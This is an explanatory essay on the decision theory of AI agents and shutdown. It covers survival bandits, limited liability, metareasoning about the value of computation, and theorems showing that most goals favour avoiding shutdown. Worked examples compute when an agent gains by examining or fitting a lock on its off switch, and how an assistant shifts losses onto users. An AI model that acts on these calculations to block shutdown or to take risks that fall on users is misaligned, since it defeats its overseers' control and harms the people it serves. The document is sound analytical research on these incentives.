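They argue that agents on low budgets will generally play safe if the horizon is long enough, because v_max grows with the number of rounds, while the difference between v_max and v_min need not grow as fast. A poor agent can escape its low budget in a few steps and then do as well as a rich one. This argument works if there is a safe way to escape, such as asking for more detail. If every option can lose, the difference keeps growing. In the example with steady and volatile options, an agent with a budget of 1 faces at least a 25 per cent chance of ruin whatever it does. Even with a very long horizon, the theorem then guarantees the safe choice only if that choice raises the chance of surviving the round by at least 25 percentage points. The steady option meets this condition, with a 5 per cent chance of immediate ruin against 40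 per cent for the volatile one. If its advantage were too small to meet the condition, the theorem would not determine which option the agent chooses.

Theorem 2 concerns the chance of surviving all the way to the end. Whenever ruin comes, the agent's total from now on is a loss of exactly its current budget. The value of an action is therefore

(chance of surviving × expected total if it survives) − (chance of ruin × current budget)

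The agent picks the action with the best chance of lasting to the end if no other action would add more to the first term than the improvement in that chance multiplied by the protected budget.

The opposite case, gambling, is the subject of Theorem 3. Call an action's upside its average reward when every loss counts as zero. In the coin game, the upside is 5 for gold and 1 for silver. If the budget is small enough, the agent picks the action with the largest upside whenever its advantage over each alternative is at least

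(v_max × the alternative's chance of a good outcome) − (v_min × the gamble's chance of a good outcome) + b

Near the end of the run, v_max and v_min shrink to zero, leaving only the budget in the theorem's condition. In the last round of the coin game, the theorem therefore guarantees that the agent flips gold with any budget up to $4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the actual limit is $8.

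These results make it hard to predict from scarcity alone whether an agent will try to keep itself running. An agent with a small budget and a long horizon has a strong reason to give up reward for safety, while one with the same budget and a short horizon may have a reason to take a risk that will probably end its operation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved a randomly generated problem with ten actions. An observer would need to know the budget, the horizon and the size of the possible losses to judge whether either behaviour is surprising.

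### Firms that maximise profit and fail

In a survival bandit, reward stays in the budget and helps protect the agent. Many agents instead have to use up their reserves to achieve their goals, as a delivery robot uses battery charge for every parcel it delivers. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) analyses firms with this conflict to test a popular argument in economics that competition drives out firms that do not maximise profits.

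In their model, a firm's capital rises and falls at random, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. The owner chooses when to take money out and how risky the business should be. Profit is the expected discounted total of the money taken out, since earnings that are never taken out are of no use to investors. Each extra pound left in the firm lowers the risk of failure, but by less than the pound before it.

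An owner who maximises profit leaves all earnings in the firm until its capital reaches a certain level, then withdraws everything above that level. Because the firm's capital never exceeds this level, a run of losses eventually reduces it to zero. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm fails with probability 1 and that the expected time to failure is finite.

Other firms may survive for ever. Suppose a firm earns an average of m a year with variance s, starts with capital y, and pays out a constant w a year. If w is less than m, its chance of never failing is

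1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

Suppose a firm earns an average of £2 million a year and pays out £1 million, with a variance of 4 when money is measured in millions. If it starts with £2 million, it has a 63 per cent chance of surviving for ever. With £6 million, the chance is 95 per cent. If it pays out the full £2 million a year, it is certain to fail eventually.

The owner who maximises profit has an instrumental reason to keep the firm running, and so builds up reserves and chooses safer business when capital is low. When capital is near zero, this owner chooses risks exactly as someone interested only in the firm's survival would, by picking the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. But the profit-maximising owner stops adding to reserves once another pound kept in the firm is worth less than a pound paid out today, whereas an owner whose terminal goal was the firm's survival would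 never take anything out.

Unlike agents in the survival bandit, the firms in Dutta and Radner's model do not gamble when they are nearly bankrupt. A bandit agent cannot lose more than it has left, but it gains from this cap only if a single loss can exceed that amount. The firms' capital changes continuously, so it reaches zero without skipping below it, and a failing firm bears every loss in full. The firms also have no final round.

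In the model, selection can also mislead an observer. If new firms enter every year, and each group is expected to include some that will survive for ever, the survivors accumulate while the profit maximisers keep failing. After a long time, almost none of the remaining firms maximise profits. Someone who studied only long-lived firms would therefore overestimate how much firms in general care about survival. This result depends on investors being willing to fund firms that do not maximise profits. Dutta and Radner argue that they usually will, because the best firms can offer a competitive return without maximising. Their argument would not hold if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

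### Who pays for the losses

When an agent has limited liability, the losses it escapes fall on someone else, often its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. For example, an AI system that trades for a company stops earning reward when the money runs out, but the company may still owe its creditors.

In the assistant example, when an extreme answer goes badly wrong, the assistant loses 10 and the user loses 100. With one round left, the moderate answer is better for the user, worth 7 on average compared with 4.5 for the extreme answer. The assistant values the moderate answer at 8 and the extreme one at 9, so it gives the extreme one. It has the right reward for every outcome and makes no mistake in its calculation, but it doesn't count losses beyond its own budget.

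Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome doesn't change the assistant's choice if the penalty already exceeds its budget. If the designer raises the penalty from 100 to 1,000, the assistant still loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore suggest making a safe alternative more attractive, and prove that this always works if the alternative has no possible outcomes in common with the action it is meant to replace. Asking for more detail leads only to a neutral reaction, which neither of the other choices can produce. Raising the reward for that reaction from 1 to anything above 9 is enough to make the assistant ask. Raising the reward for a satisfied user would instead make the extreme answer more attractive, since that answer satisfies the user most often.

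Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that if the assistant had no option to ask, the designer could not be sure of preventing the worst outcome on a low budget. In fact, the designer could still do so by adding a small positive reward for leaving the user mildly dissatisfied. Only the moderate answer can cause that reaction, so the reward would make it better than the extreme answer in the last round. But few designers would want to reward an assistant for dissatisfying people, so the paper's conclusion is about right in practice.

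A larger starting budget would also help, because the assistant would bear more of any loss. In the last round, it prefers the moderate answer whenever its budget is above 50. However, the budget in this example is a user's patience, which the designer can't simply increase, and a financial agent with more money to lose may also be able to do more damage.

### Short horizons and less thinking

These results assume an agent that works out the best policy exactly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out bounded rationality and learning, and that it assumes a single resource and known probabilities. They do consider that limited computing power may force an agent to use a shorter planning horizon than its principal would like.

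An agent with a short planning horizon acts as if the interaction were about to end. In a conversation of 200 rounds, an assistant that plans only 50 rounds ahead may give extreme answers when its budget is very low, even though it should be building up trust. Its horizon moves forward as the conversation continues, so it will make the same mistake the next time its budget is low. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how many extra rounds an agent must plan for before it switches to a safer action. Their estimate is roughly proportional to the value of the remaining rounds divided by the safer action's advantage in survival. If an action is only slightly safer, the agent has to plan much further ahead before choosing it.

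In the coin game, an agent with $1 and ten rounds to play that looks only one round ahead values gold at 4.5 and silver at 1, so it flips gold. Half the time this ruins it at once. Otherwise it has $11, can now pay a full loss, and flips silver from then on to finish with $20. It finishes with $10 on average, while an agent that plans all ten rounds is certain to finish with $11. The short horizon makes the agent take a 50 per cent chance of ruin when a safe option with a higher average is available, whereas in the ten-step example it made the agent ignore a threat and carry on with its work.

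A limited agent might also overlook the cap on its losses. If it looks one round ahead and counts the full $10 loss, it values gold at zero and flips silver. Flipping silver is the best choice with ten rounds to play, but a mistake with three. So limited thinking can make an agent too reckless or too careful, depending on which part of the problem it leaves out.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models that were current in early 2025. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3), and two were not (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The prompt gave each model $1, explained the two coins, asked it to maximise its expected return and told it to spend as much time computing as it needed. The researchers then asked which coin it would flip first. In a separate version of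 the three-round game, they told the reasoning models to answer quickly and intuitively without spending time thinking.

| Game and instruction | Best first coin | Three reasoning models | Two other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds, as much thinking as needed | Gold | All gold | Both silver |
| 3 rounds, quick answer | Gold | All silver | Not tested |
| 10 rounds, as much thinking as needed | Silver | All silver | Both silver |

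The researchers attribute the silver choices in the three-round game to bounded rationality. In their view, models that think less do not work out that they can escape most of a loss, so they make the safer choice. If this is right, more thinking made the models less protective of their place in the game, because the best plan here was to risk it.

The evidence for this is thin. The appendix contains only 13 replies, one for each model and prompt, and the researchers describe the test as qualitative. A simple comparison of average payoffs also favors silver, so a model could choose it without considering survival. The instruction to answer intuitively may have changed the kind of answer a model treated as appropriate, as well as how much it computed. Choosing silver in the three-round game also costs only about 38 cents on average if the model plays well afterwards.

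The printed reasoning gives another reason for doubt. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked backwards from the last round, applied the cap on losses correctly and found that gold was better by $6.88 to $6.50. In the ten-round game, it counted the full $10 for losing a flip that could cost it only $1. So it valued starting with gold at 4.5 instead of 9, and chose silver, which is worth 10. Silver was the right answer, but the same error would have led the model to choose silver in the three-round game too, so its switch from gold to silver is not good evidence that it weighed the longer future correctly.

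## When an agent must pay for thinking

The prompts for the coin game let the models compute for as long as they needed. Most agents can't do that. A robot that stops to calculate uses time and battery charge it could have used for its work, so it has to decide how much calculation is worthwhile before it knows the result. Researchers developed metareasoning, the theory of that decision, for game-playing and medical programs.

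### The value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good drew the theory's basic distinction in 1952. An agent with Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory however much time and other resources the reasoning takes, while an agent with Type II rationality also takes those resources into account. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits Good with bringing the idea into machine intelligence, in a 1968 paper on how a game-playing program should control its search. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that Matheson, also in 1968, reached a similar idea from a theory of how much a decision-maker should pay for information. On this view, a computation is like a report that the agent could buy before acting, and its value is how much it improves the decision on average.

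Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (available online as Horvitz, 2013) divides the value of computing into the benefit of knowing more about the problem and the drawbacks of the reasoning itself, such as delaying a medical decision. If the delay does enough harm, a rule of thumb can be a better choice than a full analysis, even for someone who thinks the full analysis would give the right answer.

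Horvitz and colleagues illustrate this with a program in their 1989 paper that advises doctors in intensive care. A 75-year-old patient suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, a delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she is not, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program can keep refining its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but the patient has to wait while it does. If the estimate is already far above the level that justifies treatment, more computing is unlikely to change the recommendation, so the program should recommend the ventilator at once.

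To write this as a formula, let b be the agent's current beliefs, and U(b) the expected value of the action that looks best given those beliefs. A computation c will change the beliefs to some b′, which the agent can't predict exactly. The value of the computation is

VOC(c) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

where E[U(b′)] is the average of U(b′) over all the results the computation might have. The first two terms cancel out unless at least one of those results would change what the agent does.

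This version treats c as the last computation before the agent acts. *Learning to select computations* (2018), by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, sets out the full version. In it, the agent also counts the improvement from any later computations that c makes worthwhile, and subtracts a penalty for running them. Russell and Wefald developed the theory around 1990, using an explicit model of what each computation might reveal. They applied it to search in the board game Othello, with results that Hay and colleagues call encouraging.

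### Deciding when to stop thinking

Hay and colleagues describe an agent's thinking as a Markov decision process. The states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are the computations it could perform, plus one action that ends deliberation. Each computation changes the beliefs and reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount. When the agent stops, it takes whichever action in the world looks best and receives that action's expected value.

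In one problem that Callaway and colleagues study, an agent must predict whether a share price will go up or down. It scores 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and it loses 0.02 for each computation, which produces one piece of evidence. Suppose the agent starts with no view about how likely a rise is, so either prediction has an expected score of 0. If the first computation points to a rise, the agent now puts the chance of a rise at two thirds, and predicting one has an expected score of one third. That gain is much larger than the 0.02 deducted, so the computation was worthwhile. The agent then uses its new beliefs to choose between computing again and making its prediction, and it repeats this choice until it decides to stop.

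Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information means knowing exactly how good each action is. A single run can exceed this limit because the evidence for and against an action may cancel out, leaving the agent back where it started. The agent can't recover the resources it has already used, so if thinking was worthwhile the first time, it is worthwhile again.

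The first derived prediction is that an agent whose whole run consists of working out one answer should end the run once any further thinking would be expected to lower its total score. Such an agent can only use extra running time to think, so at that point it has no reason to resist an operator who stops it, provided its answer still gets through. Thinking for as long as possible can greatly reduce the score. Callaway and colleagues tested agents that could simulate between two and five options before choosing one. An agent that always used every computation available scored 0.20 on average, compared with 0.66 for one that stopped at the best time.

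This prediction applies to a program that halts after answering a question, but not to the chess robot, which keeps playing after it finishes thinking about a move. In the theory, the stop action ends deliberation, and most agents begin their useful work at that point.

### Whether to think about the off switch

In the ten-step example, working yielded 7.3 and protection yielded 9, a gain of 1.7, but there the agent knew the protection would succeed. Suppose instead that the protection is a lock for the off switch, and that the agent gives it only a 0.1 chance of success. Fitting the lock uses up a step. If the lock fails, the agent still faces the 0.3 risk of shutdown, so it can expect only 6.3.

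Without knowing more, the agent should work, because fitting the lock yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6.3 = 6.57 on average, which is less than working yields. But the agent could first examine the lock to find out whether it works. There is a one in ten chance that it does, in which case the agent would gain 1.7 by fitting the lock instead of working. Otherwise, the agent would work as before. Examining the lock is therefore worth 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17, before subtracting the resources used to examine it.

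The second derived prediction is that an agent examines protective options only if it expects to gain more utility than the examination uses up. If examining the lock reduces utility by 0.2, the agent ignores the lock and accepts the risk of shutdown, even though there is a one in ten chance that the lock would protect it. If the examination consists of many small computations that each reduce utility by 0.05, a limit proved by Hay and colleagues implies that the agent performs at most 3.4 of them on average.

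If the agent can't influence the switch, it gains nothing by thinking about it. Godara and Alemán (2024) prove a related result for bandit problems in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*. The best policy never uses computation that leaves the agent's next action unchanged. Planning now for a situation that may never arise is wasteful, because the agent can wait to plan until it does. By the same logic, an agent has no reason to think today about a shutdown next month if nothing it does today would affect the shutdown.

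Survival matters again in longer tasks. With 100 steps left, working yields 70.3 and an effective lock yields 99. The gain is 28.7, so examining the lock is worth 2.87. An agent that would not give up 0.2 to examine the lock near the end of its task should be willing to give up more than ten times as much at the start of a long one.

The figure of 2.87 assumes that the agent can't use the lock without examining it, perhaps because it first has to work out how to fit it. If the agent can fit the lock without examining it, it should do so with 100 steps left, since this yields 72.27 on average. Examining the lock first would then add only 0.90. The value of examining rises by 0.03 for each extra step left, up to about 35 steps, and then stays at 0.90. Beyond that point the agent would fit the lock anyway, so examining it can only save the agent from wasting a step on a lock that doesn't work.

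The computation required for thinking provides less protection from this incentive when it is small compared with the computation required for working. Suppose each step of a software agent's task takes as much computation as writing 10,000 words, and examining the lock takes as much as writing 500. Examining the lock then takes 0.05 of a step, well below 0.17, so it is worthwhile even with ten steps left. The agent needs even less computation if someone tells it about the planned shutdown and it can see how to prevent it. This derived prediction therefore matters most for agents that would have to search for threats and for ways to avoid them.

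### The best program for a given machine

So far, the agent has decided separately each time whether to think. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that designers should compare whole programs instead. They define a perfectly rational agent by its agent function f, which gives an action for every possible history of observations. The perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest expected value V across a set of environments **E**:

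f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all functions f

Here argmax means the option that makes V largest. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program l that can run on its machine M:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that run on M

In chess, the first definition describes an agent that always makes the best possible move under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on an ordinary computer can play this way. A program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. An agent that meets the second definition must exist, because a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them will do best against a given set of opponents.

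Bounded optimality also differs from Good's Type II rationality, which requires the best deliberation before each decision. Finding that deliberation may take longer than the decision justifies. Bounded optimality depends only on the program's overall performance, including the effect of the time it spends on every kind of thinking. Russell and Subramanian point out that a program can therefore score well without representing its goal. For tasks where each unit of time lowers the score by a fixed amount, they prove that the best program is the decision procedure with the highest decision quality after subtracting the loss from its running time.

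The third derived prediction is that a bounded-optimal program may contain a protective habit that takes little computation, without reasoning about survival. The agent with the lock could run one of three programs. The first always goes straight to work, the second always fits the lock first, and the third examines the lock and fits it only if the lock works. Let k be the utility the agent loses by examining the lock.

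| Program | 10 steps left | 100 steps left | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 7.30 | 70.30 | 38.80 |
| Always fit the lock | 6.57 | 72.27 | 39.42 |
| Examine, then decide | 7.47 − k | 73.17 − k | 40.32 − k |

If half of the agent's tasks are short and half are long, and k is more than 0.90, the best of these programs always fits the lock before starting work. It needs only an instruction to do so, not a concept of shutdown or an estimate of the future.

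This program also fits the lock on short tasks, where doing so loses it 0.73 on average. The habit is still worthwhile on average over short and long tasks, and checking the length of the task might use up more reward than it saves. If checking uses little reward, a better program would fit the lock only on long tasks. Someone who watched this program only on short tasks might wrongly conclude that it valued its own operation for its own sake, since it gives up reward to stay on.

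A threat that could strike while the agent is thinking makes such habits more attractive, especially when the agent has a lot to lose. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) describes a Mars rover that has to decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. More planning usually gives the rover a better plan, but the storm may damage the rover if it plans for too long without taking preventive action. Similarly, suppose the only drawback of examining the lock is a 2 per cent chance that the operator switches the agent off before it finishes. With 100 steps left, examining the lock yields 0.98 × 73.17 = 71.7, which is less than the 72.3 from fitting it straight away.

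Habits can also reduce how much an agent loses when it is shut down. Russell and Subramanian study a mail-sorting machine that reads the address on each letter but doesn't know when the next letter will arrive. Their best program runs a fast, rough reader first and then slower, more accurate ones, so it usually has some answer ready when time runs out. In their simulation, it did about 7 per cent better than the best single reader when letters arrived at the most favourable rate. An agent that regularly saved its work for a successor would prepare for interruption in the same way. This would raise V_off, the value of being off, and so reduce the agent's reason to resist shutdown. But the mail sorter can't delay the next letter, so the example doesn't show whether saving work or blocking the switch would be the better habit for an agent that could do both.

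Someone, or some training process, still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian show how an agent could learn good decision procedures from the results it gets, with an error that depends on how well it learns each procedure and judges its quality. An agent that nobody switched off during training would get no benefit from fitting a lock, so training would give it no reason to learn the habit, even if the habit would be useful later.

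### Thoughts that pay off only together

The one-step formula can lead an agent to think too little. In the share price example, the first computation pointed to a rise. A second would either agree or leave the evidence evenly balanced. Neither result would give the agent a reason to switch to predicting a fall, so the formula assigns the second computation no benefit and the agent stops. But if the evidence were balanced, a third computation could break the tie. There is a two-thirds chance that the second computation agrees with the first, in which case the agent puts the chance of a rise at three quarters and its expected score is 0.5. If the two disagree, a third computation moves the agent from even odds to 60 per cent for one outcome, and its expected score is 0.2. Performing a second computation, and a third only if needed, raises the agent's expected score from 0.33 to 0.40 before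 deductions for computation. Each computation deducts 0.02, so the extra thinking deducts less than 0.03 on average.

In an example from Callaway and colleagues, an emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. One simulation might never give her enough confidence to leave a city alone, but two or more could. In the test with two to five options, an agent using one-step estimates scored 0.60, and the best policy scored 0.66. In the prediction problem, a method that also considered the value of perfect information did about 20 per cent better than one-step estimates on average, and up to 36 per cent better at some penalties for computing.

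Hay and colleagues prove that whenever one-step estimates favour more thinking, the best policy is also to keep thinking. An agent that relies on these estimates may therefore stop too early, but it will never continue when it should stop.

Finding a way to avoid shutdown will often take several thoughts. Suppose the lock works only if it fits the switch, which has a chance of one third, and is strong enough, which has a chance of 0.3. The chance that it works is then 0.1, as before. With ten steps left, the agent should fit an untested lock only if that chance is above 37 per cent. Learning only that the lock fits, or only that it is strong enough, would not raise the chance that far, so one-step estimates give both checks a value of zero. But an agent that planned to check the fit first, and the strength only if the lock fitted, would perform 1.33 computations on average. With a penalty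 of 0.05 per computation, it would lose 0.067 and gain 0.17. We can therefore derive a prediction that agents which judge their thoughts one at a time will neglect protection that was worth the computation needed to find it. If such an agent became better at planning its own thinking, it might begin to protect itself with no change in its goal.

### The cost of deciding what to think about

Choosing the best computations exactly is usually impractical. Lin and colleagues prove that for a broad class of planning problems, exact metareasoning is harder than solving the original problem, but at most polynomially harder, so the extra difficulty grows moderately as problems get larger. The obvious method also requires the agent to run its planner to the end to find out how its thinking would develop, and by then it already has the answer and doesn't need to decide whether to keep thinking. For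 bandit problems, Godara and Alemán find that the number of states in the metareasoning problem grows exponentially with the number of rounds and options.

The agent with the lock faces the same difficulty on a small scale. To work out that examining the lock is worth 0.17, it must estimate the risk of shutdown, the value of the remaining steps and the chance that the lock works. Making these estimates could easily use up more than the 0.17 it would gain. It could first decide whether the estimates are worth making, but that takes computation too.

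Philosophers call this the regress problem. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with a decision about how much to save for retirement. Because deliberation takes time and effort, the saver also faces a choice of how to deliberate about the amount, then of how to choose a method of deliberation, and so on. Each new level seems to improve on the last for the same reason, so it is unclear which problem a limited agent should try to solve.

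Some theorists answer that the hierarchy eventually converges to a single decision problem, and that a rational agent takes the best option in that problem. Others prove that above a certain level, deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that real agents do not respond to endless chains of decisions, and that both answers tie how we judge an action too closely to how we judge the thinking behind it. He prefers to assess the action, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate separately.

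This separation helps in judging an agent that ignores its off switch. Suppose examining the lock would reduce the agent's utility by 0.2, and the lock would have protected it. Then working instead of using the lock was the wrong action, and it reduced the agent's utility by 1.7 on average. Given what the agent knew, it was still right not to examine the lock. An observer who sees only that the agent went unprotected can't tell whether it thought badly, had no interest in staying on or had better uses for its time.

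In practice, designers avoid the regress by settling for an approximation that takes little computation. Lin and colleagues use one-step estimates but repeat them at every step, so an agent that decides to act now can still think again later. Callaway and colleagues work out in advance how to weigh a few quick estimates of the value of thinking. In the test with two to five options, their method got within 1 per cent of the best possible score. Bounded optimality takes this approach furthest, since the designer or the training process chooses the program and the agent only runs it. None of these methods guarantees that the agent will think the right amount about its off switch, because an approximation that works well on ordinary tasks may work badly on a rare, high-stakes question.

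### Language models that ration their reasoning

Language models that reason at length before answering have made the theory practically important again. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces current research on how they should use computing time back to Russell, Wefald and Subramanian. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) apply the value of computation directly, by training a model to reason only as much as a question deserves. As Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, the reward for a piece of reasoning is

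reward = log P(correct answer, with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer, without it) − γ × number of tokens

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and γ is the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. If γ is 0.001, reasoning that raises P from 20 to 80 per cent makes up for the penalty on about 1,390 tokens, while reasoning that raises P from 90 to 95 per cent makes up for the penalty on only about 54. Oh and Gobet report that models trained with this reward learn to write shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones.

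The formula has no term for continuing to operate. It assumes that the model will get to give its answer, and it includes no reward from later questions. Apart from its effect on the answer, each extra token only lowers the reward. This matches the first derived prediction, since a model that pursued only this reward would end its own run once more reasoning would no longer increase the reward it expected. But this does not show that such training makes a model indifferent to shutdown in general. If the same model later works as an agent on a task with many steps, shutdown could prevent it from finishing, and this reward neither encourages nor discourages thinking about that.

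Models can also be trained to leave some questions alone. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a model a series of problems and a fixed number of tokens for all of them. They first teach it to predict how much reasoning each problem will take and whether the problem is worth attempting, then train it to divide its tokens among them. In mathematics, it scored up to 417 per cent higher than the best alternative method using the same underlying model. If this skill carried over from exam questions to the model's own situation, the model might skip the question "could I prevent my shutdown?" when tokens are short, as the second derived prediction suggests.

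Better metareasoning can lead an agent to think less or to think more. *MetaCtrl* (2026) adds a controller that regulates reasoning as it unfolds, for models that overthink by continuing to reason when it is no longer expected to be worthwhile. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly chooses which work to do next. This agent did better than comparable agents on four benchmarks with three leading models, and it used more of its computing allowance than they did. An agent that finds more uses for its time also loses more if someone stops it early.

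The derived predictions apply to agents that ration their thinking well, at least on average. According to *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions. If so, a model might reason at length about a shutdown it can't affect, or overlook one it could easily prevent. The length of its reasoning about a shutdown would then be a poor measure of how much the model stood to gain by avoiding it.

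## Whether imperfect choosers still favour staying on

So far the agent's goal has been known, and the question has been whether protecting itself would serve it. In practice, people may not know what goal an AI system will end up with, and the system may pursue it badly. Several theorems address this by establishing what share of a wide range of possible goals would favour staying on.

### Counting goals

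Suppose a robot has three possible futures. It can be off, it can play chess from now on, or it can sweep floors from now on. The last two are possible only if it stays on. Its goal gives these futures 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, so there are six possible goals:

| Off | Chess | Sweeping | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Chess |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Chess |
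| 5 | 0 | 10 | Sweeping |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Sweeping |

Four of the six goals favour staying on, because there are more ways to be on than off. Each goal that favours being off has two counterparts that favour staying on, which you get by swapping its score of 10 for being off with its score for chess or for sweeping.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general versions of this result for Markov decision processes. They take any assignment of rewards to states, consider every way of shuffling those rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions (permutations) favour each action. In one example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost is about to catch the player on one side. They ignore the usual score and show that most permutations make it best to avoid the ghost, because a dead player can reach only one final state and a living one can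 reach thousands.

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which one it is in and follows the policy that maximises its long-run average reward. It also assumes that being off is a single state the agent can never leave, and that there are at least two other states in which the agent could remain for good. With only one such alternative, the count for and against shutdown can be equal. They also prove a result for every discount factor, but its condition is harder to meet. The futures available after one action must include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after the other.

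The bias towards staying on can disappear if the agent is short-sighted. Suppose the robot has to spend a step in a corridor before it can reach the chessboard or the broom. With a discount factor of 0, it compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor. If both rewards come from the same random distribution, each is higher half the time, however many activities lie beyond the corridor.

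The agent also has to know how to reach the extra futures. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two doors. Behind the left door, it can easily reach either of two final states. Behind the right door there are three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an enormous number. A perfect planner has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will probably never find the two hidden states, so in practice it has more options on the left. Similarly, if our robot doesn't know how to play chess, it can only compare sweeping with being off, and the share of goals that favour staying on falls from two thirds to a half.

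Even a perfect planner doesn't always prefer the route with more options. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the more flexible route is best only a third of the time, because it is a longer way to most of the places the agent might want to reach.

### Choosing less than the best

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent makes the best choice. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function that scores outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

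If n different permutations each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and the resulting settings are all different, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This is because each setting that favours A is matched with its own n settings that favour B. For the robot, A is being off, B is staying on and n is 2. The result does not apply to a robot that always switches itself off, whatever the scores, because that robot is not retargetable.

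Turner and Tadepalli show that many imperfect choosers are retargetable:

- A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that score above some threshold.
- A Boltzmann chooser picks better outcomes more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(utility / temperature). A higher temperature makes its choices noisier.
- A best-of-k sampler draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
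- A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction of a list ranked by utility. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser.

The table gives the chance that each kind of robot stays on. Each column covers two of the six goals.

| Decision rule | Off scores 10 | Off scores 5 | Off scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
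| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 20 | 58% | 67% | 75% |
| Best of two draws | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| Quantilizer, top half | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Random choice | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Every row averages two thirds. These rules depend only on an outcome's score, so over the six goals the robot picks each outcome equally often, and two of the three outcomes involve staying on. A robot that ignores its goal completely therefore stays on as often, on average, as one that pursues its goal perfectly. The counting argument still holds for imperfect choosers, partly because it depends little on how well the agent chooses.

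Noise does change how closely the robot's behaviour follows its goal. If designers manage to give a maximiser a goal that favours shutdown, it will always shut down. A Boltzmann chooser with the same goal and a temperature of 20 will shut down only 42 per cent of the time, although nothing in its goal favours staying on.

It also matters whether changing the setting changes the agent's immediate actions or the outcomes it eventually reaches. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the player starts with five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that scores each action separately and picks the highest will climb down for only a fifth of the permutations of its scores. For an agent that looks ahead to the rooms it could reach, most reward functions favour climbing down. The same kind of counting predicts that the first agent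 will usually die and the second will usually survive.

How easily an agent can be retargeted also depends on how well it explores. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards in later rooms cannot make it go there. More capable algorithms can find those rooms, which makes them easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli expect capability to matter in the same way for avoiding shutdown. In 2022 they wrote that agents trained by reinforcement learning were not yet dangerous in this way because they could not learn the complicated actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

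### Goals that training leaves open

Developers do not choose rewards at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar therefore count only goals compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They use the example of CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with its training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

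Suppose the agent enters a situation from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. Shuffling the rewards for those states does not change how well the goal fits the training, so the counting argument applies to them. Krakovna and Kramar show that if n of the states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

A state qualifies if the agent's expected number of visits to it, after discounting, can be more than 1. The threshold is 1 because the model counts the reward for shutdown only once. If the agent first reaches a state at step k and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The state therefore qualifies if the agent can reach it within 4 steps at a discount factor of 0.7, 8 steps at 0.8, or 22 steps at 0.9. If there is one such state at each distance up to the limit, the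 share of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown is at least 80, 89 and 96 per cent respectively.

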